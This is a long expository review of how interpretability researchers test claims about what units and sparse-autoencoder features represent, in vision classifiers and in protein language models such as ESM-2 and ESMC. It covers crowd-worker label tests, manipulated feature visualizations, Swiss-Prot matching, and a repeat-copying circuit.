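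The label a unit gets also depends on which labels Broden contains. Bau and colleagues tested labels for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, that people had already found interpretable. They asked crowd workers whether each label described most of the image patches that activated the unit most strongly. In the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, against 82%, because Broden has few labels for simple patterns. The automatic labels were therefore worst for early units, which are the easiest to test with drawings. For one unit in the fourth layer, the method assigned "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", so pixel labels don't solve the cup-or-curve problem.

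In the study's most useful result for a realist, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of one another, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. If people could find a nameable concept in any direction, the mixtures should have matched as many concepts as the original units. So the alignment between units and concepts is a fact about the trained network. However, a later layer can undo the rotation exactly, giving a network with identical outputs and far fewer nameable units, so good performance doesn't require units that people can name.

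### When the picture and the behaviour come apart

Feature visualization generates an image to activate one unit and doesn't need a list of concepts. The curve team counted these images as causal evidence. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested how far such images can be trusted. They began with networks they had deliberately altered to produce misleading images.

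Geirhos and colleagues built their "fooling circuit" from two existing units in InceptionV1, one for feathers and one for donuts, and a small classifier that tells photographs from the synthetic images that feature visualization produces. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. For photographs, its signal shuts off the donut unit's path to a new output unit, and for synthetic images it shuts off the feather unit's path. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. When they rewired the whole last layer this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

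The researchers' second trick, which needs no classifier, exploits the fact that visualization drives a unit far beyond any activation that photographs produce. They added units that stay inactive on photographs and take over only at those extremes. Visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another image classifier, ResNet-50, then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy didn't change.

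Ordinary training is unlikely to hide a Mona Lisa in a network, but the tricks do show that a unit's picture and its response to photographs can be unrelated. Geirhos and colleagues therefore looked for a milder version of this mismatch in the unmodified InceptionV1. They used the last layer, where training assigns each unit a known category. If a picture made for the "cat" unit shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should excite roughly the same earlier units as a photograph of a cat does. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity was no greater than that between photographs from unrelated categories. It rose only in the last third.

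This is a serious problem for pictures of deep units. It is weaker evidence against pictures of curve detectors, which the check didn't cover. A curve detector has only a few layers below it in which the network could process a synthetic image differently from a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no improvement to the method can make it reliable for every network. Suppose a unit's response is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and visualization finds the images with the highest and lowest responses perfectly. Guessing 0.5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 0.5, and no rule for reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. This is because two units could have the same pair of extreme images, while one responds near 0 to all other images and the other responds near 1. The pictures can't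 even guarantee a correct answer about whether the response to a new image is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Guarantees become possible under strong assumptions, such as that the response changes very slowly from one image to the next.

The proof concerns the worst case. A thousand photographs wouldn't be enough to determine an unrestricted function either, but researchers still learn from them. Researchers have to measure how much the pictures reveal about the units that training actually produces.

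### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If pictures convey what a unit detects, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in the laboratory in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit in InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate it. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

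The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time when they had synthetic pictures as references. They were right 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly excited the unit, which the researchers had included as a baseline, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people in a second experiment. Units that earlier researchers had selected as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that published examples are unusually clear.

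The task was deliberately easy, with one photograph from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom. It also didn't test the main argument for synthetic pictures, that they isolate causes. Photographs of dogs can't easily show whether a unit responds to the eye or the whole face, while a picture built from noise might. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering part of a photograph with a square. Participants saw two copies, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one where it reduced it least, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and also did the task themselves. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic pictures, 66–67% with other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. The synthetic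 pictures therefore helped a little, but the study didn't find their supposed causal advantage.

Newer and larger models do not make the task easier. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. With natural photographs as references, people scored about 80% on the easy task for every model, and none of the newer models beat InceptionV1, the oldest in the comparison. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which are still very strong responses. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic pictures it fell almost to chance.

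A unit with a low score may still respond to something coherent that nine pictures fail to convey. But nine pictures are often the only evidence a reader gets for a claim like "this unit detects dog heads", and they evidently show little about how the unit behaves when it is less strongly activated. For the curve detector 3b:379, the team had checked photographs across the whole range of activation.

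In most of these models, a unit's depth didn't predict how well people did. In two models trained on captioned images, the later layers were easier, and the study skipped the very first layers. Pictures from early layers therefore aren't reliably easier to read, and the advantage of these layers seems to be that researchers can trace the wiring and draw the stimuli.

### Agreement between methods

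Defenders of the curve work argue that they can study a neuron with many different tools, and that if all the results agree, they are unlikely to be missing anything big. They never claimed that feature visualization was enough alone. Geirhos and colleagues accept part of this argument. They recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other methods such as real photographs. They add that even this combination may fail, because other researchers have shown that natural examples can be manipulated too.

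The reply works well for curve detectors because some of the methods are independent. Inspecting the weights would expose a fooling circuit, and the circuit would have to produce the expected responses to drawn curves as well as photographs. Other methods overlap more than they appear to. The attribution pictures were made by feature visualization, and a unit's top photographs and its synthetic picture both show only what activates it most strongly. The reply is much weaker for a deep unit such as a dog-head detector, because drawn stimuli and readable wiring are the first kinds of evidence to become unavailable, and most of what remains overlaps.

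### Sparse autoencoders in current vision models

Recent work has mostly moved from single units to features found by sparse autoencoders. Many of the models studied are now encoders, which turn an image into lists of numbers for other programs to use. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images to captions, and the DINO models learn from images alone. Researchers still commonly name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

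In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) replaced this with a test closer to the drawn-curve test. They first matched features from CLIP and DINOv2 to attributes that people had annotated, such as "striped belly" on a bird. Because an autoencoder may split such an attribute into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, they let a small group of features count as a match. They also subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder, since a large enough set of random features will match some annotations by chance.

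Klotz and colleagues then built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, for example a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. A feature that only tracked the kind of bird that tends to have stripes would fail this test. Larger autoencoders matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on the edited pairs, so some of their apparent matches were probably correlations. The existing metrics the team examined couldn't reliably tell a trained autoencoder from an untrained one.

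Those metrics also give conflicting results. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. They used one program to caption each part of an image. A language model then named a feature from the captions and predicted the feature's activity on new images. The average correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every autoencoder reconstructed the vision model's activity well. This score didn't correlate with a rival measure of whether a feature has a single meaning, and neither agreed closely with the standard technical measures. The low scores may partly reflect bland captions. Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with human judgement on only two features, and found a correlation of 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Still,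 a paper that reports just one of these metrics has not shown that its features are interpretable.

Unlike InceptionV1, transformers pass information between distant patches, so a feature can fire at one place because of something elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) estimates which patches caused a CLIP feature to fire, then inserts patches in order of estimated influence and measures how quickly the activation recovers. The activation recovered much faster than when the researchers inserted the patches where the feature was most active. The highlighted regions that people use to name features can therefore show the wrong part of the picture.

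Even the right region may contain several properties that could explain a feature's activity. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found two features that fire on almost the same parts of the same images, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. To distinguish such features, the team turned a feature up or down inside the encoder and used a second network to convert the altered activity back into an image. They then asked a language model that accepts images to predict which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more, for 1,000 features in each setting. Adding the altered images to examples of high and low activation raised accuracy by between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight settings and lowered it in the other. Adding low-activation photographs to the high-activation ones had helped more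 in every setting, much as ordinary photographs had provided most of the benefit in the human studies. Accuracy never reached 77%.

Most of these tests concern what makes a feature fire, and there is less evidence about how the network uses it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) includes experiments that steer the image generator Stable Diffusion, where an intervention visibly changes the output. Gu and colleagues took a step towards a circuit by identifying which features of individual patches, in the next-to-last layer, most influence a feature of the encoder's summary of the whole image. Shifting the patches along the directions of those features changed the summary feature fairly consistently. This intervention on the network itself supports the claim that the later feature depends on the earlier ones. It covers only the final step of the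 computation, whereas the account of the curve detectors goes back to the pixels.

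## What do the features in protein language models match?

People can judge whether the photographs that activate an image feature show dogs, but they can't tell by looking at a string of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that it binds zinc. Researchers therefore compare the features of protein models with databases. This leaves less room for personal judgement than naming features from pictures, but the results depend on what the databases contain and on the rules for declaring a match.

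### Filling in missing amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists write each kind of amino acid as a letter, so the insulin chain begins MALWMRLLP. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. During training, a program hides some of the letters (about 15% for the widely used ESM-2 models) and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at filling them in. The smallest ESM-2 model has 8 million weights and six layers, and each layer represents every amino acid in the protein with 320 numbers, which researchers call the layer's neurons.

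ESM-2 isn't trained on a protein's shape or function, but both affect which amino acids are likely to appear in its sequence. Evolution tends to preserve the amino acids that make a binding site work. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. A model can pick up these regularities without learning any physics. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, cite earlier work suggesting that protein models do this, storing common sequence patterns and contacts.

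The outside facts come from several sources. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the UniProt database, lists which positions in a protein form a binding site, a chemical bond or a domain (a distinct functional or structural unit). Laboratories have determined the structures of many proteins, and the AlphaFold program has predicted many more. InterPro sorts proteins into families, whose members usually descend from a common ancestor.

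### Scoring a feature against Swiss-Prot

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2 model, using 5 million proteins. For each layer, they trained 20 autoencoders with different settings, kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot annotations on a sample of proteins, and rescaled each of its 10,240 features to run from 0 to 1.

They then compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, such as particular domains and bonds, on 50,000 proteins. An annotation is either present or absent at each position, but a feature's activity is a number, so they needed a threshold above which the feature counts as "on". For each pair of feature and concept, they tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the one that scored best.

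The score, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of a feature's "on" positions that lie inside an annotated region. Recall is normally the share of annotated positions where the feature is on, but many features are much more specific than the annotations. One feature responds to just two positions in a type of domain hundreds of amino acids long. It was on in every such domain in the test and nowhere else, yet its ordinary recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore defined recall as the share of annotated regions in which the feature is on at least once, which raised this feature's recall to 1.

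Here is an invented example. Suppose the test proteins contain 40 zinc fingers (small domains that hold a zinc atom), each 25 amino acids long, and a feature behaves like this:

| Threshold | Positions where the feature is on | Of these, inside zinc fingers | Zinc fingers hit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 400 | 100 | 36 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
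| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The best F1 is 0.69. Simon and Zou count anything above 0.5 as a match, so this counts as a zinc-finger feature. With ordinary recall, the F1 for the same row would be only 0.08, because the feature is active at 40 of the 1,000 zinc-finger positions. The looser definition of recall is reasonable for a feature that marks one spot in a domain, but it gives the feature a name that covers much more than the feature responds to.

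To guard against chance matches, Simon and Zou split the proteins in half. They looked for matches in one half and counted only those that also scored above 0.5 in the other.

### Features, neurons and shuffled weights

Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered 143 concepts, and the neurons covered 15. Simon and Zou take this as strong evidence of superposition.

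The first comparison overstates the difference, because a layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. About 25% of the features matched in the best layer, against 14% of the neurons. The 25% may itself be too high, because the method counts pairs of features and concepts and so could count some features twice. Elsewhere, the paper reports that fewer than 20% of features have a Swiss-Prot label. The number of concepts is better evidence that single neurons are the wrong place to look. It still doesn't prove superposition in the strict sense of more features than neurons, since 143 concepts would fit into 320 neurons. The network could store them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

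Simon and Zou's most valuable check was a randomised control. They shuffled the numbers within each set of weights in ESM-2, which destroys whatever the model learned, and repeated the procedure. No features in the shuffled model matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds matched a single type of amino acid, such as glycine.

The glycine result occurs because the letter at each position is part of the input, and some of the input information remains after passing through random weights, as it did in BERT. A glycine feature in the trained model is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything about glycine.

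The lack of matches in the shuffled model rules out two explanations that would make the real model's matches less meaningful: that an autoencoder can extract binding sites and domains from any scrambled version of the sequence, and that with so many features and labels, some pairs would score above 0.5 by chance. Simon and Zou tried only 6 autoencoder settings per layer for the shuffled model, compared with 20 for the real one, but that can hardly explain the difference between zero matches and thousands.

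So training put information related to these concepts into the network. The control can't show exactly what that information is, since a trained model might track a binding site or just the protein family that has it. A match also doesn't show that the model uses the feature, although Simon and Zou did run a small steering experiment.

### Larger models, and features for families

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeated the matching test on a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion weights. The model's features matched 233 of 476 concepts. In the smallest model, autoencoders of the same two designs matched only 72 and 95. A bigger protein model therefore seems to represent more of the concepts biologists have catalogued, or to represent them in a form that autoencoders can separate more easily.

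Adams and colleagues tested how many features in a 650-million-weight version of the model are specific to one protein family. They used each feature to predict whether a protein belongs to an InterPro family, and called the feature family-specific if the prediction's F1 score was above 0.7. Many features passed. One responds strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of enzymes, but barely responds to similar helices in other proteins. It would be wrong to name this feature "helix", even though every region that strongly activates it is a helix.

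Other features respond to helices in many protein families, but only under certain conditions, such as at the start of the helix or when the helix is buried inside the protein. Features for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, also respond across many families. The model seems to combine general descriptions of a protein with something like a list of families.

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. According to MIT News, their features were most likely to encode protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

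Features that match protein families are real findings about what the model represents. They also make other matches harder to interpret, because proteins in the same family tend to share binding sites, folds and functions.

### Labels written by language models

Most features can't be named from database entries, so researchers have used general-purpose language models to describe them. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins that activated the feature to different degrees, along with the proteins' database entries, and asked for a description. Claude then used the description to predict the feature's highest activation in each protein of a new set. The median correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.72. Descriptions of features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly were nearly as accurate as the rest.

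This is a real test of the descriptions, since a bad one would have led to bad predictions, but it is fairly easy. Claude could see each new protein's name, family and recorded function, and it had to predict only how strongly the feature responded somewhere in the protein, not where. A description could therefore lead to good predictions by naming the right family, even if it was wrong about which part of the protein matters. Claude did less well on a feature for a structural pattern that occurs in proteins with very different functions, which we would expect if it was relying on families.

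The largest labelling effort so far covers ESMC, a newer family of protein models that the research organisation Biohub (2026) announced in May 2026. The autoencoder for the 6-billion-weight version has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at each position. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that a system of GPT-5 agents wrote a description for every feature. The labels include 3,096 for structural motifs and 2,984 for binding sites for other molecules. Biohub describes the process as mapping features onto known biology from protein databases.

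A label for every feature should raise suspicion, because a process that always returns a description can't identify the features that have no good one. In the smallest ESM-2 model, fewer than a fifth of the features matched Swiss-Prot annotations. The share is probably higher for ESMC, which is far larger and whose labellers could use more than one database.

The database entries are external to the protein model, but the labels GPT-5 writes after reading them are hypotheses about the features, as "curve detector" was, rather than ground truth. Because GPT-5 wrote each label from those entries, their agreement is little evidence that the label is right. Better evidence is that the label correctly predicts where the feature will be active in proteins that weren't used to write it.

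Hu and colleagues tested the features without testing their labels. They trained a simple classifier to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes by the reaction they speed up. The classifier was right 78.9% of the time when given only a list of each enzyme's 64 most active features, and 85.6% of the time when also given the strength of each feature. Assigning each enzyme the class of its closest match in BLASTp, the standard program for finding similar protein sequences, was right 80.5% of the time.

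The classifier doesn't use the descriptions, so shuffling all 16,384 of them among the features wouldn't change its accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that the features carry information about enzyme function, but it doesn't test whether GPT-5 named them correctly. Hu and colleagues looked up the descriptions of the most informative features and found that they made biochemical sense. For enzymes that break bonds using water, for example, the top feature's description mentions a typical arrangement of the catalytic amino acids. This is mildly reassuring, but GPT-5 may have taken the enzyme's class from the database entry.

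### Matching features to shapes

Another way to avoid gaps in the databases is to compare features with measurements of the protein's shape. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee did this for the smallest ESM-2 model in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (August 2026). For each amino acid, they computed 44 numbers from the AlphaFold structure of the 21-amino-acid stretch around it, including how sharply the chain bends and twists and how many other parts it touches. A few of the numbers describe the mix of amino acids instead. They then trained a classifier for each feature to predict from these numbers where in a protein the feature is active.

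They tested the predictions by shuffling the active positions within each protein 100 times and checking whether the real positions fitted better than the shuffled ones. They corrected for testing 10,240 features. In layer 4, geometry predicted about 93% of the features significantly better than chance.

Geometry predicted 93% of the features to a statistically significant degree, but most of the predictions were weak. Setlur and colleagues measured their strength by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect prediction. Guessing would score about 0.01 here, because a feature is typically active at only 1% of positions. On new proteins, 82% of the significant features scored below 0.3, and only 6% scored above 0.6. Still, a few hundred features follow local shape closely.

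Shuffling also makes statistical significance fairly easy to reach, because active positions often come in runs, as do bends and twists, and shuffling scatters the active positions. A stricter test would keep the runs together by sliding each protein's whole pattern along the chain. The scores on fresh proteins are safer evidence because they don't rely on the shuffle.

Geometric measurements are most useful for making feature labels more specific. For example, four features in layer 4 share an InterPro label for one large domain, but the measurements can distinguish them by which parts of the domain they respond to.

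The AlphaFold structures are predictions, and AlphaFold, like ESM-2, learned from patterns in evolution, so the two could agree because they share the same mistakes. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and check a small set of proteins against experimentally determined structures. With a larger check of that kind, protein shape would be about as independent a test of a model's features as the radius of a drawn curve is in vision models.

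### Millions of comparisons

Matching 10,240 features with 433 concepts at five thresholds requires about 22 million comparisons per layer. A search this large will find some impressive matches by luck, especially for rare concepts, and Simon and Zou included concepts with as few as 11 annotated regions. But the matches also had to hold up in the second half of the proteins, and the same kind of search found nothing in the shuffled model, which is good evidence that they aren't just luck.

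They also chose each autoencoder for its agreement with Swiss-Prot. This is legitimate because the choice didn't use the second half of the proteins, but it means the published counts describe the best of 20 attempts rather than a typical one.

Choosing the threshold afterwards can also hide what the feature does below it. Picking the best of five thresholds won't inflate the score much when there are thousands of positions to count. In the invented example, the best threshold is 0.5, and the feature counts as a match even though it is also active between 0.15 and 0.5 at another 350 positions, 290 of them outside zinc fingers. A single F1 score at the best threshold can't rule out a second function, which is why the curve team looked at the whole range of activation.

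### Shared ancestry

The half of the proteins that Simon and Zou held back is not fully independent of the other half, because they split the proteins at random and close relatives can end up on both sides. A feature that recognises one family by a quirk near its binding site can pass the test in the second half because the same family appears there too, with the same quirk. Calling it a "binding site" feature implies that it will also respond in unrelated proteins that bind the same molecule.

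The databases can make this worse. Curators often base a protein's entry on what is known about a well-studied relative, so a model is partly matching a record of which proteins are related.

Researchers can reduce the problem by limiting how many related proteins they include. Setlur and colleagues grouped proteins that share at least 30% of their sequence and took at most one from each group. Adams and colleagues also grouped proteins at 30% for their family test. This stops large families from dominating the results, though distant relatives can share less than 30% of their sequence and still have the same fold.

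The enzyme experiment offers some evidence that the features capture more than obvious kinship. BLASTp found no relative in the training set for 123 of the 974 test enzymes. The feature classifier's top five guesses included the correct class for 62% of these. Hu and colleagues also held out whole classes of enzyme and tested whether the features could be used to predict the broader type of reaction. The feature classifier picked the right type out of seven 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a classifier that used only short strings of letters and 14% for guessing. Kinship too distant for BLASTp to detect could still explain part of these results.

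A sharper test would change a protein's function without changing its ancestry, much like editing a picture of a bird to change its belly from solid to striped. A public review of InterPLM on PREreview suggests a similar test, which is to check whether binding-site features change in related proteins that have lost the function.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, presented at a 2026 conference, offers partial evidence that features track function rather than just family membership. It compares normal proteins with versions that have one amino acid replaced, whose effects laboratories have measured. Proteins lost more function when the replacement silenced an annotated feature at more positions. The mutant and the original have the same ancestry, so a feature that only coarsely tracked the family should have changed little. But a harmful replacement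 often changes an amino acid that the whole family has preserved, which also makes the protein look less like a member. To separate loss of function from loss of family resemblance, researchers would need replacements that destroy the function but are otherwise ordinary for the family, and others that are unusual for the family but harmless.

### Missing entries

Incomplete databases make features seem less meaningful than they are. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that curators had entered only about 350 short motifs in a leading database by 2025. A feature that matches no database entry may be meaningless, or it may track something biologists haven't catalogued.

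Simon and Zou found a few apparent false alarms that a second database listed as real. Looking for outside confirmation is right, but treating every false alarm as a probable gap in the records makes the feature's label impossible to refute. The same problem arose with the faint curves that only the attribution pictures revealed. A fair test would check all of a feature's false alarms, or a random sample of them, against an independent source and report how many it confirms and how many it contradicts.

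### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

Simon and Zou's counts come from one autoencoder per layer, so they don't show how many features would reappear after retraining from a different random start. Changing the autoencoder's design does change the results. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, two kinds of autoencoder with the same number of features, trained on the same small model, produced 287 and 844 matching pairs. Adams and colleagues got more family-specific features when they allowed fewer features to be active at once or made the autoencoder larger.

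Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* explains that a small autoencoder might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. All of these features can accurately describe information in the model. As with the curve features in InceptionV1, the number of features depends partly on the researcher's settings. It is therefore safer to claim that the model represents metal binding than that feature number 5,000 is its metal-binding unit.

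Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProtSAE* that ordinary autoencoder features mix several concepts and are named only after training. Their autoencoder uses the annotations during training, so that each of a chosen set of features learns to predict one concept. The resulting features match the annotations better, and each concept is assigned to a specific feature. But a match is then much weaker evidence about how the protein model organises proteins, because the autoencoder was trained to produce it, and is about as informative as a successful probe.

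## Is anything known about how protein models compute?

A feature can match a binding site perfectly without explaining how a protein model gets from a sequence to a prediction. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of the steps in between, using two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. It covers a narrow skill, detecting that a protein contains the same stretch of amino acids twice.

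Repeats can arise when a DNA-copying error duplicates part of a gene. The copies then mutate separately, so they may be similar but not identical. A model can often fill in a hidden amino acid in one copy by using the other.

The team built three versions of this task. In the first, a random sequence of 200 amino acids contains two identical copies of a segment 10 to 30 long. The second uses natural proteins that contain two identical copies of a segment, and the third uses natural proteins whose copies differ at up to half of their positions. In the third version, the hidden amino acid is the same in both copies but sits next to one that differs. The team also tried copies with insertions or deletions but dropped them because the models did badly on them.

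| Type of repeat | ESM-3 accuracy | ESM-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence, identical copies | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Natural protein, identical copies | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Natural protein, copies with substitutions | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| Natural protein, copies with insertions or deletions | 42.9% | 48.1% |

The random sequences serve the same purpose for protein models as drawn curves do for vision models. The experimenters inserted the repeat themselves, and the answer can't be inferred from anything else in the sequence.

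### Finding the circuit

Both models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, computing how much each position takes from every other one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks consist of ordinary neurons and process each position separately.

To find out which components matter, Pomerants and colleagues paired each sequence with a corrupted version, in which they had replaced every amino acid in the copy without the hidden position. They used gradients to estimate how much the prediction would change if each component's activity switched from its value on one sequence to its value on the other. Then they built circuits from the highest-ranked components and measured faithfulness:

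F = (L_circuit − L_corrupted) / (L_full − L_corrupted)

Each L is the average log probability the model assigns to the correct amino acid. L_full is the whole model's score on the original sequences, and L_corrupted is its score on the corrupted ones. L_circuit is the score on the original sequences when everything outside the circuit is set to its activity on the corrupted ones. Subtracting L_corrupted removes the part of the score that doesn't depend on the repeat.

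The team accepted a circuit once F reached 85%. Suppose the full model gives the right amino acid a probability of 82%, corrupting the sequence lowers this to 11%, and the circuit alone gives 61%. The log probabilities are about −0.2, −2.2 and −0.5, so F is 1.7 / 2.0, or 85%. A circuit can therefore pass while giving the right amino acid a much lower probability than the full model does.

In ESM-3, the circuits used about 14% of the model's components for identical repeats and 17% for approximate ones. In ESM-C, they used about 25% for all three tasks. These percentages understate the size of the circuits because each MLP block counts as one component, even though it contains thousands of neurons. The average ESM-3 circuit for approximate repeats included nearly all of the model's MLP blocks and 158 of its 1,152 attention heads.

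Keeping only about 3% of the neurons in each of those blocks narrowed the circuit further and preserved most of its performance. But the selected neurons varied considerably across five runs on different samples. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in at least one circuit, only 3,394 appeared in four or more. The heads were much more consistent, with 149 out of 180 appearing in four or more.

The circuit for approximate repeats worked on identical repeats at least as well as the circuits found for identical repeats, but those circuits didn't work as well on approximate repeats. ESM-3 therefore seems to have a core mechanism for repeats and some additional components for handling mutations.

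### Three stages

Of the 149 steady heads, 99 attend to positions a fixed distance away and 43 favour particular amino acids. The remaining seven are induction heads, a type known from text models, which find the matching place in an earlier passage and copy from it.

Pomerants and colleagues propose that these components work in three stages. In the early layers, the fixed-distance heads gather information about neighbouring amino acids, while neurons respond to single amino acids or to groups of similar ones. In the middle layers, the induction heads attend from the hidden position to its counterpart in the other copy and raise the probability of the amino acid they find there. At this stage, neurons that fire inside repeats often lower the probability of the correct amino acid. In the late layers, the MLP blocks adjust the probabilities.

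The circuit as a whole has passed an intervention test, but the evidence for its stages is weaker. It comes mostly from gradient estimates of how much each group influences the others, and from converting intermediate activity into amino acid predictions as though it were the model's final output. The paper sensibly calls the result a "plausible computational path". The evidence is weakest for how the early layers help the induction heads find the right place when the copies differ. A more direct test would be to disable the fixed-distance heads and check whether the induction heads then attend to the wrong position. For the curve detectors, by contrast, the weights show how early pieces of curve combine into longer ones.

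These findings describe how the models succeed. For approximate repeats, the analysis included only sequences on which the model got more than 80% of the eligible positions right, and only if corrupting the other copy of the repeat changed the prediction. The model could use another mechanism for the excluded proteins.

The team also examined the failures separately and found that most involved short repeats with many mutations. When a quarter to a half of the positions differed, ESM-3 was right 45% of the time for repeats of up to 10 amino acids and 96% of the time for repeats longer than 25. The team then started with identical repeats and gradually mutated one copy. The estimated contribution of the induction heads changed little at first, then dropped sharply at 30–40% substitutions for repeats of length 10 and at 75–80% for length 30. The proposed mechanism therefore weakens in roughly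 the conditions where the model starts to fail. This is encouraging because the team hadn't used failures to find the circuit, although the experiment covered only 40 proteins per length and again relied on gradient estimates.

### The substitution table

The corrupted sequences could have biased the result. The team made them by replacing each amino acid with its highest-scoring substitute in BLOSUM62, a table of how readily amino acids replace one another in evolution. They later described some of the circuit's neurons as responding to groups of amino acids from the same table. If this method of corruption had caused those neurons to be selected, their presence in the circuit would be weak evidence of how the model computes.

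In an appendix, the team addresses this by corrupting the copy in other ways, such as shuffling its order, hiding it or using the least likely substitutes. The resulting circuits share a core set of components, and a circuit found with one kind of corruption keeps most of its faithfulness under another. When the team shuffled the copy instead of using BLOSUM62, 83% of the original neurons reappeared, as did 73.5% of those labelled with BLOSUM62 or other biological groups.

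Most of the biological neurons therefore don't depend on the choice of corruption, but they are less stable than the rest. Some of the missing quarter may reflect run-to-run variation in which neurons are selected. The bias could also work in the other direction, because a neuron that responds equally to isoleucine and valine won't change when one replaces the other. Corrupting the sequence this way can therefore hide the kind of neuron it was suspected of producing.

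The evidence for the labels is weaker than the evidence for the neurons themselves. Each neuron received the best-fitting label from a fixed list, but amino acids that often replace each other in evolution also tend to be chemically similar. Isoleucine and valine, for example, are similar in both ways, so a neuron that responds to the pair could be responding to either kind of similarity.

### Physics or stored statistics?

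Copying from a repeat requires no knowledge of how proteins fold. But ESM-2 contains enough information about folding for ESMFold, which is built on it, to predict a protein's shape from its sequence alone. ESM-2 has either learned some physics or stored statistics about which amino acids change together in evolution.

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested these possibilities in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. They first looked for sequences on which physics and memory should lead to different predictions. Cells can make shortened versions of a protein, called isoforms. One isoform of myoglobin, the oxygen-storing protein in muscle, is missing two helices that normally cover a patch of water-repelling amino acids. With the patch exposed, the usual fold becomes improbable.

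ESMFold, AlphaFold2 and OmegaFold (another predictor built on a language model) nevertheless predicted almost exactly the same shape for the isoform as that piece has inside the full protein. The average deviation was about 1 ångström or less, smaller than the distance between neighbouring atoms in the chain. Many of the 18 isoforms tested showed the same pattern, often with high confidence from the predictor. This is good evidence against the physics hypothesis, though Zhang and colleagues had no laboratory structures for the isoforms and relied on biochemists' expectations that they would be unfolded. The result also fits an earlier finding that ESM-2 does better on proteins with more relatives in its training data. The number of relatives shouldn't matter to a model that calculates folding from physics.

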